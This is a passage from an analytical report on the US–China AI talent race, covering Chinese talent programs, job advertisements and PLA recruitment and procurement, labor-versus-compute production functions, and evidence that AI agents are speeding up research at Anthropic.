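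By 2019, six Chinese national ministries or agencies ran 13 talent programs, and local governments ran at least 183. The National Academies warn that these programs are hard to track reliably because there are so many and some have been renamed to avoid outside scrutiny. The US Defense Department has stopped updating its lists. Budgets are also a poor guide, since Young Thousand Talents used less than 0.5 percent of China's spending on academic research, according to Physics World. State programs may also miss the moves that matter most to AI. Sheehan and Zhuang do not report whether any of their ten returnees came back through a state program, and Yang is important because of the company he founded.

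### Whether losing researchers predicts decline

China is the best example of a country that has lost researchers without its AI program weakening. It had a net loss of 1,729 researchers in Carnegie's sample, yet its models are closer to the American frontier than those of any other country. Retention rates do not rank programs correctly either. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its researchers and China 69 percent, but China's program is much stronger.

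China can lose a larger share of its researchers than the United States and still keep more of them because it trains so many. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Of the sampled authors, 57 percent originated in China and 69 percent of those stayed, so homegrown researchers working in China make up about 39 percent of the sample. The United States produced 13 percent and kept 89 percent of those, or about 12 percent of the sample, so comparing only retention rates would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

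A smaller country that lost people suddenly would be a fairer test. Russia seems to fit, since many programmers and scientists left within months of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. But Western governments restricted Russia's access to advanced chips at the same time, and Western companies withdrew. If Russian AI has fallen further behind since then, the cause could be the loss of people, chips or business partners. Russia was also not at the frontier before 2022, so its case cannot show how quickly a leading program would weaken.

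The United States may provide a clearer test, because it is restricting the inflow of people while keeping its advantage in chips. A 2020 order bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers, and Ma has urged Washington to revoke it. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Its breakdown by subject implies about 266,000 in 2024–25, or 28 percent fewer. Nearly a quarter of those students were in mathematics or computer science.

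Simon argues that broad restrictions hurt American research more than they hurt China, which responds by improving its own universities. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the DeepSeek study's related conclusion that visa curbs alone cannot close the talent gap with a country that trains its own researchers. Both arguments are plausible, but American models still lead, so the restrictions have not yet produced a visible decline.

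It may be too early to see the order's effect on the companies that build frontier models. A student kept out in 2020 might have finished a doctorate in 2025 or 2026 and only then joined a company. Graduate students publish before they graduate, so the loss would appear at NeurIPS first, and some of America's 12-point fall since 2022 may be due to it. The effect on the companies would come several years later, and by then they may have hired from elsewhere or may need fewer people.

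## Job postings and recruitment by defense-linked institutions

Author counts and migration records cover people who already have jobs. Analysts read an employer's job advertisements to learn what it plans to do next. They also study how military institutes recruit, because a state that wanted its own frontier model might assemble the team there, where outsiders who test commercial models would have no access.

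### What an advertisement can reveal

A detailed job advertisement can reveal a project. In spring 2021, an institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, advertised two jobs in Nanjing. One was for an engineer to write software that detects and tracks objects in video, and the other was for a designer of aircraft structures to help test and build drones. According to the advertisements, the army, navy and air force all use the institute's products. Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise found both advertisements while searching Chinese job boards for CSET (*Assessing China's AI Workforce*, 2023).

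Other notices reveal much less. 国防科技大学 (2026), the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, publishes a list of the officers it wants to recruit for 2026–27. The first entry is for one man with a doctorate in computer science, software engineering or integrated circuits, to work in the university's computer college in Changsha. The list describes the work only as "scientific research", so an outsider can't tell what the project is.

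Job postings can also contain clues about hardware and urgency. An employer that asks for experience with Huawei's AI chips probably uses them, and one that wants a dozen engineers for the same role within two weeks probably needs them urgently. A single posting is weak evidence of either, since employers often reuse old text.

Job advertisements don't show whether anyone was hired. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022) cites a 2020 estimate, by a center under China's industry ministry, of 0.09 candidates per job in computer vision and 0.2 in language processing. If the estimate was right, employers could have filled at most one computer vision job in eleven. A large number of advertisements may therefore mean that an employer cannot find the people it needs. Some employers also advertise jobs they have no immediate plan to fill, to collect résumés or to look as if they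 are growing.

Experienced researchers rarely find work through job boards. Gehlhaus and colleagues found mostly junior positions among AI-related job postings, and suggest that employers fill senior ones through referrals, social networks and university partnerships. Job postings are therefore least likely to reflect the hiring of the few hundred people who can train a frontier model.

### CSET's 6.8 million advertisements

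CSET's data on Chinese job advertisements come from April to July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are of little use for measuring Chinese demand today, but later counts have the same methodological problems. CSET and AMPLYFI, a British machine learning company, collected the advertisements from four large job boards and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Advertisements left |
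|---|---|
| All advertisements collected | 6,808,298 |
| Technical occupations | 955,432 |
| At least one AI keyword in the title or description | 58,229 |
| Employer is the PLA or one of 13 defense-affiliated universities | 81 |

The technical occupations include web developers and IT support staff, who could join an AI team with little extra training but mostly don't work on AI. The keyword search removed 94 percent of the advertisements for these occupations, but an advertisement needed only one keyword to be kept, and 34 percent of those kept contained the word "robotics". The 58,229 advertisements therefore include many for engineers for automated factories, so the total is a poor measure of demand for people who build large models.

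Three coastal regions accounted for 78 percent of the AI advertisements. The region around Shanghai had 41 percent, the Pearl River Delta in the south 29 percent, and Beijing and its neighbors 9 percent. This is roughly the distribution one would expect for hiring by China's technology companies.

The advertisement data are more useful where they disagree with other measures. Suzhou, near Shanghai, ranked sixth among Chinese cities for AI job advertisements, but a state-affiliated research center ranked it only 18th for AI competitiveness. The city's factories probably explain its high rank for advertisements, since 51 percent of them mentioned robotics. Shandong province had more university AI degree programs than any other province but ranked ninth for advertisements. Peterson and colleagues think some graduates from such provinces may be leaving to find work, which a count of degree programs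 would not show.

It is hard to infer an employer's purpose from the skills it advertises for. The team searched for surveillance work and found 2,877 AI advertisements with a surveillance keyword. Of these, 1,057 mentioned facial recognition, which is also used to unlock phones. Only 58 of the 2,877, or 2 percent, named one of China's national surveillance programs, and the team does not claim that the other employers are connected to surveillance.

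CSET collected its data only once, so it could not measure a trend. Gehlhaus and colleagues also warn against comparing their totals directly with American ones, because the American databases cover job boards differently. CSET has since developed a measure for the United States that counts only AI development jobs. A similar count for China would suit analysts of frontier programs much better.

### Newer Chinese data

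Researchers at ShanghaiTech University have built a database that covers about 40 million online job advertisements from January to April 2026 alone, nearly six times CSET's whole collection. According to the project's summary, the raw data go back to 2022 and total 743 million records. The team updates the database every month, so it can show trends.

The ShanghaiTech team designed its database to study how AI changes ordinary jobs, not to identify who builds AI models. The researchers warn that online job advertisements overrepresent office jobs and large cities, and they caution against treating the totals as national employment. This bias matters less to an analyst looking for AI laboratories, which are mostly in large cities, than to one looking for a military site in a remote county.

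China Daily's *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (2026) reports graduate recruitment data from Maimai, a Chinese recruitment platform. In the first five months of 2026, AI-related campus openings rose by 47.3 percent, while all campus openings rose by 3.56 percent. AI's share of new graduate posts rose from 26.41 to 37.56 percent.

Part of that growth may be relabeling. For every 100 campus openings a year earlier, the figures work out to about 12.5 more AI openings and about 9 fewer other openings. If employers had relabeled all 9 by adding AI skills to their descriptions, relabeling would account for about 70 percent of the growth. The true share is probably lower, because some of the other jobs must really have disappeared, but an analyst cannot determine it from the totals.

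AI-related posts make up more than 80 percent of Alibaba's openings for 2027 graduates and more than 90 percent of Baidu's, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt as industry shifts from model* (2026). The article links the hiring to the commercial use of models and reports that companies are looking beyond top algorithm researchers. An Alibaba recruiter told China Daily that the company's openings cover large language models, models that also handle images or sound, AI infrastructure and applications. The split between these areas would be more informative than the total, since a company that hires mainly for infrastructure is probably preparing to train or run larger models, while one that hires mainly for applications may be selling what it already has.

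DeepSeek's plan to at least double its staff revealed the company's ambition but not its next project, because it applied to every department.

### Why only 81 advertisements came from defense institutions

Defense institutions placed 81 of the 58,229 AI job advertisements in CSET's dataset, or about 0.14%. Nine universities placed 79 of them, and the other two were PLA advertisements in Nanjing. This small share does not show that China's military had little interest in AI.

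Peterson and colleagues warn against that conclusion. They think the PLA recruits mainly through defense job boards, university fairs, industry events and internal channels, none of which they searched. The size of the problem depends on what share of defense vacancies appeared on the four commercial boards:

defense AI vacancies = advertisements found ÷ share of vacancies on the boards

The 81 advertisements represent about 810 vacancies if the boards carried a tenth of the total, or about 8,100 if they carried a hundredth. Nobody outside China knows the share, so the count is consistent with either a modest program or a large one.

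The study's definition of a defense institution also kept the number down. Peterson and colleagues counted advertisements from the PLA and from 13 universities on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. They did not count advertisements from the state-owned companies that build China's missiles, warships and military electronics, which together hire thousands of graduates a year. The timing of the search may also have lowered the number. The PLA now advertises for officers in September and for civilian staff in November. If it did the same in 2021, Peterson and colleagues missed both rounds because they searched from April to July.

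The 79 university advertisements are not typical even of those universities, because only six came from a main campus. The rest came from research institutes the universities had set up elsewhere, often with local governments. Beihang University, a leading aerospace university in Beijing, placed 30, none for jobs in Beijing. Fourteen were for jobs in Kunming, more than 2,000 kilometers away, and half of those were at a center for unmanned systems. Young institutes far from the capital probably need commercial job boards more than a famous campus, which can hire its own students.

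The content of the advertisements is more useful than their number. The institutes sought engineers in image recognition, navigation and flight control, and the most common keyword in Fujian, the province with the most advertisements, was robotics. This suggests that the institutes were working on drones and other autonomous machines.

### How China's military recruits

The PLA hires civilians for technical and managerial posts through a national examination. According to 央广网's *2027年军队文职人员公开招考工作全面展开* (2026), registration for the 2027 intake ran from 5 to 10 November 2026, the examination is on 13 December, and the military begins approving hires in May 2027. The announcement does not give the number of posts, so an analyst would have to count them in the lists candidates choose from.

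These notices may help show whether anyone took the job, which commercial advertisements do not. *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, issued by the military's political department (中央军委政治工作部), bars applicants who withdrew in the past three years after the military had publicly named them as proposed hires. The PLA therefore publishes at least some names before appointments are final. An analyst who saved those lists could look up what the new employees had studied or published.

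The military recruits officers separately. In September 2026 it began its yearly direct recruitment, mainly from universities in China's Double First-Class program for building world-class institutions, according to 人民网's *2026－2027年度直接选拔招录军（警）官工作全面展开* (2026). Lists like the one from 国防科技大学 give a discipline for every post, so an analyst could count the computer science posts each year and notice a sudden increase.

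Some recruits are hired through scholarships rather than job postings. Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, describes a scholarship that goes to 2,000 students a year. Defense companies or China's nuclear weapons program sponsor the students, who must then work for their sponsor for five years.

### Counting defense graduates

Chinese universities publish yearly reports on where their graduates find work, which give analysts a record of actual hires. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defense companies had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them, far more with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees. Three quarters of the recruits came from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities under the industry ministry that includes Beihang.

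The CSET figures imply that about 4,500 Seven Sons graduates joined defense companies in a year. Joske, who used the same kind of report for 2017 and 2018, puts the number at more than 10,000, or just under 30 percent of the graduates who found work. Their different definitions probably explain most of the gap. CSET counted direct hires by state-owned defense companies, while Joske counted everyone who entered the wider defense system.

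Most of the graduates in both figures will work on things like aircraft, ships and missiles rather than on AI. But if only one in fifty of Joske's 10,000 were an AI specialist, the Seven Sons alone would supply the defense sector with 200 a year, more than twice the number of defense advertisements in CSET's sample. This is another reason to distrust CSET's low count.

Analysts disagree about how to classify the Seven Sons. Joske thinks they are more accurately called defense universities than civilian ones, since they spend about half of their research money on defense. Murphy, in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, says they are neither military academies nor typical civilian universities, and argues that American universities should not refuse all collaboration with them. The graduate figures support some of Murphy's caution when interpreting job postings. If 30 percent of employed graduates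 enter the defense sector, most do not, and an AI post at Beihang could be for defense or civilian work.

To identify the laboratory behind an advertisement, an analyst can use the database introduced in Joske's report and maintained by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. In 2019 the database covered 159 institutions, 92 of them rated "very high risk", including 52 that belonged to the PLA. Joske's team also found more than 160 defense laboratories at civilian universities, many of which hide their military connection in English. One type, for example, is called a Ministry of Education laboratory, sometimes with "B-category" added.

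ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes a version with more than 180 institutions, which the institute now updates every month. In November 2026, ASPI added a computer vision laboratory to the list of major defense laboratories at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. Updates like this are more relevant to AI than the risk ratings, which combine the number of defense laboratories with factors such as past espionage. Shanghai University, for example, has a high rating partly because of its links to China's territorial claims at sea.

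The database is also becoming harder to check. After ASPI launched it in 2019, some of the Chinese government and university pages it cited disappeared. ASPI keeps the dead links because they are sometimes the last public evidence of details such as a university's security clearance.

### What purchasing notices add

The PLA also publishes requests for companies to bid on work, which reveal much more about its interest in AI than its job advertisements do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 375 a month. In CSET's 2021 sample, the PLA had placed two AI job advertisements in four months. The years and definitions differ, so the gap between these figures does not measure growth.

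The requests can be specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to create deepfakes, track ships and submarines, and test encryption methods, including one that Japan's government used until 2013. The authors think the PLA gives this much detail because it wants bids from companies outside the traditional defense industry, which need to know what they are bidding for.

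Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret them as requests for experiments and prototypes, and found none for major weapons systems. They cannot tell whether any of the projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. Purchasing notices, like job advertisements, show what an institution wanted but not whether it got it.

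Other researchers cannot easily check the study because the original documents are no longer online and it omits references to individual requests, which are considered sensitive. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual reality equipment and data collection, and it does not count requests by task. The total of 9,000 is therefore better evidence of wide interest than of how much the PLA spends on any one capability.

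Contract awards show who does the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that 11 of the 15 organizations with the most AI contracts were state-owned companies or defense-affiliated research institutes. But nearly three quarters of the study's 338 contract winners were newer suppliers from outside the traditional defense sector, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). Both can be true if the traditional suppliers each win many contracts and the newer ones each win only a few.

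Newcomers to military contracting can be obscure. QOSHE describes an IT company with 266 employees in China's coal region, which the PLA banned from bidding for a year because it submitted false documents. If a company like this hires an engineer for a military contract, the advertisement will look like one for any other IT job, and a count of defense recruitment limited to defense institutions will miss it.

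Purchasing records also reveal hardware, which job advertisements seldom mention. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List for their military ties. The customers included five of the Seven Sons and a PLA unit. The records did not show that every sale included Nvidia products, but some buyers had asked for Nvidia chips by name.

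### Detachment 201

A Chinese analyst studying American military recruitment in the same way would have noticed Detachment 201, a unit the US Army created in June 2025. The Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to serve in it: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. All four kept their civilian jobs.

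The appointments would have added only four people to a count of military AI recruits. The recruits' backgrounds are more informative, because three of the four worked or had worked for companies that train large models. Their appointments show that the Army wanted advice from the industry and was willing to depart from its usual career path to get it. No job board would have shown this, since the Army approached the executives directly and then announced the appointments itself.

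In the same month that the Army appointed four executives from AI companies as part-time advisers, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Together, the appointments and the contract suggest that the military uses commercial models. The appointments did not show that the Army was about to build a frontier model, because four part-time advisers cannot train one, and an army that planned to buy AI from these companies would have at least as much reason to recruit their executives.

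### Whether defense hiring points to a military frontier model

Most of the evidence suggests that China's military also names the AI models it wants to use in its procurement requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick, describes such requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek's models and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyze flight paths. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025.

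As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. Both favor tighter export controls, and their argument depends partly on the military's reliance on companies that train models with American chips. But the requests support their view, because a unit that already had a better military model would have little reason to ask for DeepSeek's.

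These requests are also for far too little computing power to train a frontier model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 990 trillion operations per second. At 35 percent utilization, they would take about 125 years to perform the 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations estimated earlier for GPT-4. A July 2024 request was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer. Even if each core-hour were an hour on an A100 chip, a very generous assumption, the total would be less than a fifth of the GPT-4 estimate.

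These public requests make a large, open military program unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about a small, secret one. The PLA would not publish a request for 25,000 chips if it wanted to hide their purpose, and it might not let an ordinary unit in Anhui use a secret model, or even know about it.

A job advertisement is evidence of a military frontier program only if it lists skills that such a program needs and other military projects don't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the PLA is training its own frontier model. An advertisement for an image recognition engineer should not change that estimate, because the PLA would need such engineers for its drones anyway. An advertisement for people who can keep a training run going on 10,000 chips might be ten times as likely to appear if the program exists as if it doesn't, which would raise the estimate to about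 34 percent.

None of the job titles that Peterson and colleagues quote from their 81 advertisements is of that second kind. Their absence is only weak evidence that there was no such program, and it doesn't indicate whether one began later. Few developers anywhere were training very large models in 2021, and senior engineers are rarely hired through job boards.

The Chinese government could also have a commercial laboratory build a model for the military. The researchers would stay on the company's payroll, so recruitment by defense institutions might not rise. Changes at the laboratory would then be a better sign. According to Joske, many PLA purchasing notices require bidders to hold security credentials, which the Chinese authorities grant to whole companies and universities at three levels of secrecy. If a frontier laboratory obtained the highest level, or began to require security vetting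 for engineers who run its largest training clusters, that would be stronger evidence of a military frontier model than a large increase in drone jobs at Beihang.

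## Whether a larger talent pool means a stronger program

The number of researchers does not by itself decide how strong a national AI program is. The Carnegie Endowment counted more NeurIPS authors working in China than in the United States in 2025, yet in December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight Chinese models are some months behind.

How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the best proprietary models, whose weights are not released. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag of open models at about four months. The lag is longer on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), as the best open-weight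 model on those tasks. In April, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's lag at eight months.

Other analysts compare scores instead of dates. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent by October. These figures suggest that China is catching up, but a gap in scores also shrinks when the leading models approach the maximum score on a test.

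All these estimates compare public models. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that AI companies have stronger models that they use only internally. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the estimates understate the gap between the two programs.

### Three explanations and what they predict

A larger talent pool may take several years to improve a country's AI capability. If the number of authors in each country changed steadily between Carnegie's figures for 2022 and 2025, China overtook the United States early in 2025. Nearly half of China's active AI researchers are still students. If researchers need three or four years to go from publishing papers to running a large training project, China's lead in authors would not affect its models until 2028 or 2029.

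Compute may be the constraint. By the rough calculation given earlier, China's lag would grow to about ten months if its compute fell to a tenth of America's, and shrink to about six if it rose to a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. The paper quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap may be widening.

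The count may also miss the people who can train frontier models. If there are only a few hundred of them and most work in the United States, China's lead among 25,000 authors would have little effect on its models.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 | Prediction for 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent leads by years | China's lag shrinks even if its share of chips does not grow | Chinese models draw level or nearly so | A lag of six to eight months at the end of 2028, despite a growing lead in authors |
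| Compute is the constraint | The lag changes only when the ratio of chips does | China catches up only if it makes, buys or rents far more chips | Chinese models that draw level with a seventh of America's compute |
| The count misses key people | The lag changes when a few senior people move | Laboratories with similar staff numbers and chips produce very different models | Teams without experienced leaders that do as well as teams with them |

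More than one of these explanations could be true, and the events of 2026 do not settle which. The narrowing gap in scores fits the first, but the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Compute cannot be the whole explanation either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi.

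### Researchers and compute in one equation

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. The one they usually apply to AI research is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = A[αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the research a program produces, L is its research labor and C is its compute. The parameter A measures the program's overall productivity, α is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1, and ρ determines how easily labor and compute can replace each other.

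Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a program minimizing its costs will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

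Suppose α is 0.5 and a program has one unit of each input, so it produces one unit of research. It then hires ten times as many researchers but gets no more compute.

1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.8.
2. If σ = 1, the function simplifies to √L × √C, and output is √10, or about 3.2.
3. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

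At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the output.

The same equation can be used to compare the two countries. The table sets both American inputs at 1, so China's are 1.19 for NeurIPS authors and about a seventh for compute.

| σ | China's research output, as a share of America's | Researchers China would need to match America |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | No number would be enough |
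| 1 | 41% | 7 times as many |
| 2 | 54% | 2.6 times as many |

A 19 percent lead in researchers is therefore much too small to make up for a sevenfold shortage of chips at any of these values. Even if people matter much more than chips, with α at 0.8 and σ at 1, China's output would be only 78 percent of America's. The equation predicts weaker models whenever the lead in people is small and the shortage of compute is large, so China's weaker models are not evidence that researchers don't matter.

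The calculation treats every author as equally good and each country as a single laboratory. It also covers only research and omits the compute developers then need to train large models with the better methods researchers find, so it probably understates how much the chip shortage hurts China.

### Why estimates of σ disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other.

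Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. With that σ and an α of 0.5, a program with ten times the researchers would produce 4.6 times as much research.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. They did this because researchers often need to test an idea at close to the size of the largest models, and those models kept growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

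The two results differ because the price of a single operation fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did. In both cases the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for other things, but if they do so as its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

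The data are too limited to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and some wages come from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because that estimate holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

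Other economists assume a value for σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ between 0 and 1, but this can't be compared with the other figures because it describes how research tasks combine with one another, not how people combine with chips.

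The right value of σ may also depend on how much time a program has to adjust. A laboratory that loses access to chips this year must continue its existing projects with fewer experiments, which suggests a low σ. Over several years, its researchers can learn to get more from small experiments, which suggests a higher σ. China has been under export controls since 2022, long enough for some of that learning to have happened.

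### What skill can do with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of skill making up for limited compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, and that it came close to o1 on some benchmarks. But o1 came first, so DeepSeek's researchers already knew the approach would work.

Epoch AI asks whether a laboratory can compete with a tenth of its rivals' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A laboratory with less compute could invent better methods, copy others' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models, which developers loosely call distillation. None of these closes the gap if its richer rivals benefit just as much.

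The richer side probably invents more, although scarce compute does push researchers toward risky ideas for saving it, and DeepSeek has produced several. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, and some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. Richer laboratories can also pay more, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. According to Epoch AI, Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

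Other teams can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a team copying the work must still figure out which details matter and run its own training, while the leader keeps advancing. Researchers who change employers take methods with them, though they move both to and from the leader. Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap in compute.

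Distillation helps most. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several times over, though not by the full factor of ten. That guess fits the latest figures surprisingly well. By the rough calculation above, a lag of 93 days would be expected of a country with half the leader's compute. China has about a seventh, so something else must account for a factor of about 3.5. Distillation could explain all of it, but so could better Chinese research or a test that happens to suit Kimi. An analyst who credits the whole factor to China's talent pool cannot rule out the alternatives.

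### Whether a few dozen people matter more than thousands

The equation counts every researcher equally, but some contribute far more than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 each contribute as much research as 25 of the others. Those 1,000 then produce about half of all the research. If the United States has 60 percent of them and 34 percent of the other authors, while China has 25 percent and 41 percent, America's share of the total is 47 percent and China's is 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that an imbalance among the best researchers could reverse the ranking by headcount.

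Studies of scientists in other fields support the idea that a few people can matter a great deal. Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used both events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. A science department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations when it lost 10 percent of its people, compared with 0.05 when it lost 10 percent of its facilities, and only the loss of people did lasting damage. Dismissing star scientists did the most harm.

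*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studied the country that gained talent, comparing American patents in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new people whom the émigrés drew into those fields, rather than from established inventors becoming more productive, so a count of arrivals would have missed it.

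A star's influence on immediate colleagues seems to be smaller. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

Waldinger's result is the most relevant to whether talent or compute matters more, and it favors talent. But German universities could rebuild after the war, whereas a Chinese laboratory can't easily replace chips that the United States won't sell. Compute also makes up a much larger share of the cost of AI research than buildings did of the cost of prewar chemistry. The gains from China's Young Thousand Talents program came largely from giving capable scientists more money and larger teams, so people and resources seem to be complements there too.

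The evidence in AI is mostly anecdotal. The returnee Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, whose Kimi model is now closer to the frontier than any other open-weight model. But Yang is famous because Moonshot succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally qualified returnees whose companies failed.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having many labs lets China try many ideas without depending on any one lab, but it also divides a limited supply of chips and experienced people. If a frontier model requires both in one place, China's researchers could be collectively stronger than its best lab, and the strength of its program would depend on whether Beijing or the market brought the chips and people together.

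### When AI agents do the research

So far L has meant people, but in leading American laboratories it now also includes AI agents, which write code, run experiments and increasingly decide which experiment to run next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or roughly $22 an hour. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

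METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on a whole company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on models, compute and headcount. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup.

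Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument. The main public measurement is a capability index, on which Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

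Tadepalli accepts the speedup but disputes the 80 percent. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and some of the progress then comes from that compute. Under his formula, AI would have to multiply research labor by 3.5 to double the pace of progress without more compute. If research compute also doubled, doubling labor would be enough. He concludes that AI's share is below half.

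An earlier estimate fits both accounts. METR (2026) calculated in July that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and agents raised code output eightfold, each researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive. In Tadepalli's formula, that would raise progress by a factor of about 1.8 with no extra compute. But the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the increase in useful code, as Anthropic itself says.

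These results change what a count of researchers can show. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labor after the arrival of capable AI is

L = H + E/c

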